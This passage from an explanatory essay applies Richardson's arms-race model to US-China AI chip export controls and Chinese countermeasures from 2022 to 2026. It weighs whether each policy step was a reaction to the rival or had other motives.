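North would also add 10 in the first year if it reacted to South, with a = 0.5 and a smaller push of 7, since 0.5 × 10 − 2 + 7 = 10. An observer can tell the two cases apart only if South's spending changes for an unrelated reason. If a banking crisis had cut South's starting budget from 10 to 4, the reacting North would have added only 7, while the indifferent North would still have added 10.

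Export controls are easier to study than budgets because they come in dated steps with published reasons. Richardson's equation fits them only loosely, since an export ban adds nothing to a country's own arms and is meant to hold down the rival's. It is still useful to ask, as with the coefficient *a*, whether Washington would have imposed the controls if China had acted differently.

### The October 2022 chip controls

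The American chip controls are among the government actions most likely to be a reaction to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the main rules on October 7, 2022. According to the Bureau's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), they restricted exports of certain advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, as well as dealings with supercomputers. The Bureau made the target clear in a later announcement, which described the aim as restricting China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

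The rules also broke with the trend of earlier restrictions, which had mostly fallen on named companies such as Huawei. Three weeks before the rules came out, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America needed as large a lead as possible.

That June, CSET researchers had reported that nearly all the AI chips they could identify in Chinese military purchase records were American designs, which gave officials a reason to act. But officials were responding to years of Chinese military modernisation, and no single Chinese step prompted the rules.

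China's responses are easier to date. It complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and from August 2023 it required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. On December 3, 2024, one day after another round of American chip controls, it banned sales of both metals to the United States. The ban's timing and named target are about as strong as public evidence of a reaction gets.

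Some of the American tightening was a reaction to an American company. Nvidia had designed slower chips for China that fell just within the 2022 limits, and the bureau rewrote the limits in October 2023 to cover those chips.

### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the bureau issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It extended the chip controls and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a worldwide licence requirement, with countries sorted into tiers. Eighteen countries were in the top tier, while many others faced limits on how much computing power they could import.

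Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026) lists keeping strategic competitors away from advanced American and allied AI as one of the rule's aims. Officials had China in mind, but China was already under stricter controls, so most of the new restrictions fell on countries such as India and Switzerland. The rule's result on the target test is therefore mixed.

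Companies were due to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025. Days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it would stifle American innovation and offend dozens of friendly countries. No Chinese concession prompted the withdrawal. The administration did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, so it remained in law but unenforced for a year and a half.

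The withdrawal did not free Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries to buy advanced chips, although some exporters had wondered whether it did. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) reports Commerce guidance that companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China still need a licence for chips going anywhere outside the United States, because that requirement is older than the diffusion rule.

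### How far the January 2026 rule went

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. Press accounts of what followed give different impressions of how much Washington gave up. The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), resolves most of these differences. A "presumption of denial" means officials will normally refuse a licence.

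| Export | Policy before January 15, 2026 | Policy after |
|---|---|---|
| H200-class chips from the United States to users in China | Presumption of denial | Case-by-case review, with conditions |
| The same chips sent to China from a third country | Presumption of denial | No change |
| The same chips to Chinese companies' sites in other countries | Presumption of denial | No change |
| Faster chips, to China | Presumption of denial | No change |

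The ceiling is a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 21,000. TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists the H200 at 15,832 and AMD's MI325X at 20,919, just under the limit. Nvidia's newer B200, at 36,000, is far above it. For each product, a seller can ship no more than half as many units to China and Macau as it ships to US customers, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips first.

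Reports also differ on what the government collects. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026) lists a 25 percent government cut of revenue among the rule's conditions, but the list of conditions in the rule's preamble includes no such payment. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes a 25 percent tariff on eligible chips that enter the United States on their way to China, which fits the Commerce text better.

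Chinese companies received far fewer chips than Washington approved. Licensing data that a House committee released in November cover approvals for nearly 880,000 chips. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that 272,000 of these were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Alibaba had asked for about 950,000 and got permission for 75,000. Then Beijing held up imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express, and several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, but did not explain why.

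The easing was real but limited to one class of chip, and its practical effect depended on the Chinese government. A government trying to hold down a rival's computing power at every opportunity wouldn't have offered it. The best explanation is probably commercial, because Nvidia had lobbied for months for permission to sell the chips.

### A tightening that both sides suspended

The clearest exchange of moves concerns which companies count as blacklisted. On September 29, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions on listed companies to any firm in which they own at least 50 percent, according to its *News and Updates* (2026). Before this Affiliates Rule, such firms could escape the blacklist.

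Ten days later, China announced new restrictions on exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China suspended its restrictions and the Commerce Department suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from November 10, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) reports that the department has since extended the suspension.

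The ten-day gap alone wouldn't prove much, because China was also fighting American tariffs that year. The paired suspensions are better evidence, since the two governments negotiated them together. They also show that countries respond when a rival eases off, which people who talk about arms races tend to forget. In Richardson's equation, a positive value of *a* means that a country slows its build-up when its rival cuts back.

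### Penalties for old shipments

Fines for past exports are easy to mistake for new action against China. In February 2026 the bureau announced that the equipment maker Applied Materials would pay about $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the value of the goods, for shipping chipmaking machines to China through South Korea without a licence. The shipments took place in 2021 and 2022 and went to a company that had been on the blacklist since 2020. Bosch's $36 million settlement that June concerned sensors and car software for Huawei, some of it from as far back as September 2020. A chart of fines by year would therefore appear to show a crackdown in 2026, when the increase mostly reflects old rules and slow investigations.

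These cases show that the controls bind companies, including foreign ones. But they are weak evidence that the government was reacting to anything China did in 2026, since prosecutors and regulators are supposed to enforce the law whatever the rival is doing. The criminal case against a co-founder of Super Micro Computer is closer to a response to current events. Prosecutors accuse him of helping to send servers with Nvidia chips to China, and he has pleaded not guilty.

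Some tightening had a commercial motive. In August 2025, for instance, the bureau ended a scheme that let a few foreign chipmakers supply their factories in China without individual licences. In its announcement, the bureau complained that no American-owned factory had the same privilege.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently still rent them. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced American chips, partly because data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that nearly matched the best American ones, a White House official accused the company of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China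 clash over AI* (2026) reports that China's government rejected the allegations.

The bureau released a rule against such renting on November 16, 2026, and published it three days later. An exporter now needs a licence to supply a data centre abroad if it knows the centre gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of 758 H100 or H200 chips. Linked data centres count together. The exporter must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule also requires licences for exports to five more countries and makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own designs manufactured abroad. It doesn't cover data centres in the United States.

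The rule does well on target and sequence because it closes a route that Chinese companies were using. It also goes beyond earlier practice, though the Commerce Department's texts conflict on this point. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's earlier advice that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations. The bureau now maintains that its October 2023 rule already covered much of this renting. Companies that followed the earlier advice have reason to see the new restrictions as a change.

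Domestic politics probably affected the timing. The bureau's announcement describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split inside the government. Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls, had left his position as head of Nvidia earlier that month.

The next day, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). This is a threat, and an observer should wait for China to act before counting it as a response.

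| Step | Target | Sequence | Trend | Other motives | China's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rules | China | Followed years of modernisation | Sharp break | Weak | Controls on metals |
| Diffusion rule | Mostly other countries | No single Chinese step | Sharp break | Some | None clear |
| H200 permission | China, in its favour | Followed lobbying by Nvidia | Reversal | Strong | Limits on imports |
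| Affiliates Rule | Blacklisted firms, many of them Chinese | Followed use of a gap in the lists | Extension | Weak | Rare-earth controls, then paired suspensions |
| Remote-access rule | Mainly China | Followed renting by Chinese firms | New area of control | Some | Threat |

The evidence that China reacts to American steps is stronger than the evidence that America reacts to particular Chinese ones. American officials responded mainly to China's growing capability and to the ways companies got around the previous rule. This is still a reaction, but it is slower and less mechanical than building a battleship each time a rival builds one.

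### Why the race language stayed the same

Trump promised in 2025 to win the AI race, and in September 2026 he said that "whoever wins AI, wins". His administration loosened the chip controls between those two statements and tightened them two months after the second. If race language followed policy, it should have faded when Washington let Nvidia sell to China.

Officials could keep the language because supporters and opponents of chip sales can both claim to be keeping America ahead. In January 2026 the bureau said the H200 rule was needed to secure the benefits of "U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Ten months later the bureau introduced the remote-access rule by calling the United States the global leader in AI.

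Export controls are also useful in trade talks, as the Affiliates Rule showed. Miller & Chevalier note that the government has increasingly used them as a foreign policy tool, rather than mainly for national security.

The race frame hardly changed while the policy went back and forth, so it can't explain the timing of the policy changes. Lobbying, trade talks and disputes between departments explain it much better. The frame may still explain why the government kept returning to chips.

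### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed restrictions on exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. News reports often ran together two things in the announcement that differ in force:

| | New list of controlled technologies | Registration before export |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft, open for comment until November 15 | In force from October 16 |
| What exporters must do | Nothing until a final version takes effect | Register exports of the listed technologies, even those already under way |
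| Effect | 14 bans and 26 licence requirements, if adopted unchanged | Officials learn who is exporting what |

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) gives both counts and finds no precedent for such a registration duty in earlier revisions of the list. In its interpretation, Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license. A consultant in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) points out that export controls usually aren't bans.

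According to ChinaTalk, the draft covers the core technology of large models that pass any of three thresholds: 10²⁶ calculations in training, 2 trillion parameters (roughly, a model's size), or a place in the world's top ten on some measure. As of October 20, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold, and four had reached the second. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports a further condition, that the models were trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could harm the country. Technology that is already public, such as released model weights, is exempt.

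China's draft export control list doesn't single out the United States, whereas the American rules apply to China by design. An analyst in Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reads the draft as a response to Western restrictions in general. A clearer case of a response to the United States came in 2020, when China added algorithms to the same list after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American business.

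The latest draft may respond more to a company than to a government. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Beijing had the deal reversed. The draft now requires registration when control of Chinese technology passes to a foreign owner, which would cover a similar sale.

Motives other than rivalry explain much of the draft. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the commerce ministry cites attacks on critical infrastructure, misuse by non-state groups and the need to keep AI under human control. These are the government's own reasons, but they fit some of the contents, such as limits on software that writes malicious code by itself. Protecting trade secrets would explain much of the rest. However, the draft goes well beyond the trend, because earlier additions to the controls in recent years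 mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and batteries.

The American rule on remote access came a month later. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, had told The National that it was only a matter of time before Washington answered. The timing is consistent with a reaction to the Chinese draft, but the content is not, because the rule concerns Chinese companies' use of American chips, a dispute that began long before the draft.

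### Talks between the two competitors

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in late September 2026 to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) describes the dialogue as established, with its next exchange due by November. It describes the channel only as something the two countries had "agreed to establish", so the channel was still an aim under the four classes for provisions.

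Trump still used race language. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he says that America won't slow down and that "we're leading China by a lot". Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and wanted to prevent misunderstandings, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). The leaders met on November 19, three days after the remote-access rule came out. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted Xi speaking more generally about keeping AI under human control.

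The incident channel has some precedent. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The channel would go further than either if it comes into operation.

Such talks are weak evidence against the existence of a race, though people who doubt that there is one sometimes cite them. Rivals who fear each other have good reasons to talk, and Washington and Moscow kept building missiles after they set up a hotline in 1963. The dialogue does count against the simplest version of the race story, in which every gain for one side is a loss for the other, since both governments evidently think the same accident could harm them both.

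### When talk causes action

All five tests are meant to see past talk, but critics of race rhetoric fear that talk can itself cause action. Richardson's equation can account for this. Officials rarely know the rival's true level of arms, y, so they respond to their estimate of it, which alarming speeches can raise. Talk can also increase g, the push for spending that doesn't depend on the rival's arms.

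The American reaction to China's 2017 plan is the best example. The plan was largely a wish list, but some Americans took its goal of world leadership by 2030 as a schedule and were impressed. That November, Eric Schmidt told a conference in Washington that China would catch up by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030, adding that the Chinese government had said so. In June 2018 the Pentagon created a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In August Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt went on to chair. The commission's final report in 2021 cited China's ambition to overtake the United States within a decade as a reason for urgency, and recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The American export rules of October 2022 included such controls.

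The early links in this chain are fairly strong, because the people involved cited the Chinese plan, but the later ones are weaker. The defence act that created the commission also contained the Export Control Reform Act, which the Commerce Department still cites as its authority for the chip rules. But Congress had wider worries about technology transfer when it passed that law. The Pentagon had also started Project Maven in April 2017, three months before the Chinese plan came out, so some of the build-up would have happened anyway.

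Race arguments can also stop a government from acting, as they may have done when Trump rejected pleas for more AI regulation. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, made a similar argument part of its stated legal reasoning and gave officials instructions based on it. In the opening section, Trump argued that America was in a race with adversaries, that its companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win, and that state laws stood in the way. He set up the task force to challenge those laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones and withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them.

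Even so, the order doesn't prove that the race frame caused the policy. Trump gave other reasons, including the difficulty of complying with 50 sets of rules and a complaint that some states were forcing ideological bias into AI models. Companies had an interest in fewer rules even without competition from China. An administration that favoured deregulation might have issued much the same order and justified it differently.

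The reasonable reply to the critics is that talk sometimes causes action, but this has to be shown in each case. That means finding out who used the argument, whether the decision-makers heard it and relied on it, and what happened when people made the same argument in different circumstances. For example, in the summer of 2025, Ted Cruz and other supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation told Congress that America needed the ban to beat China, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Five months later, the same argument appeared in Executive Order 14365. The argument had hardly changed, so the different result must owe a lot to who was deciding.
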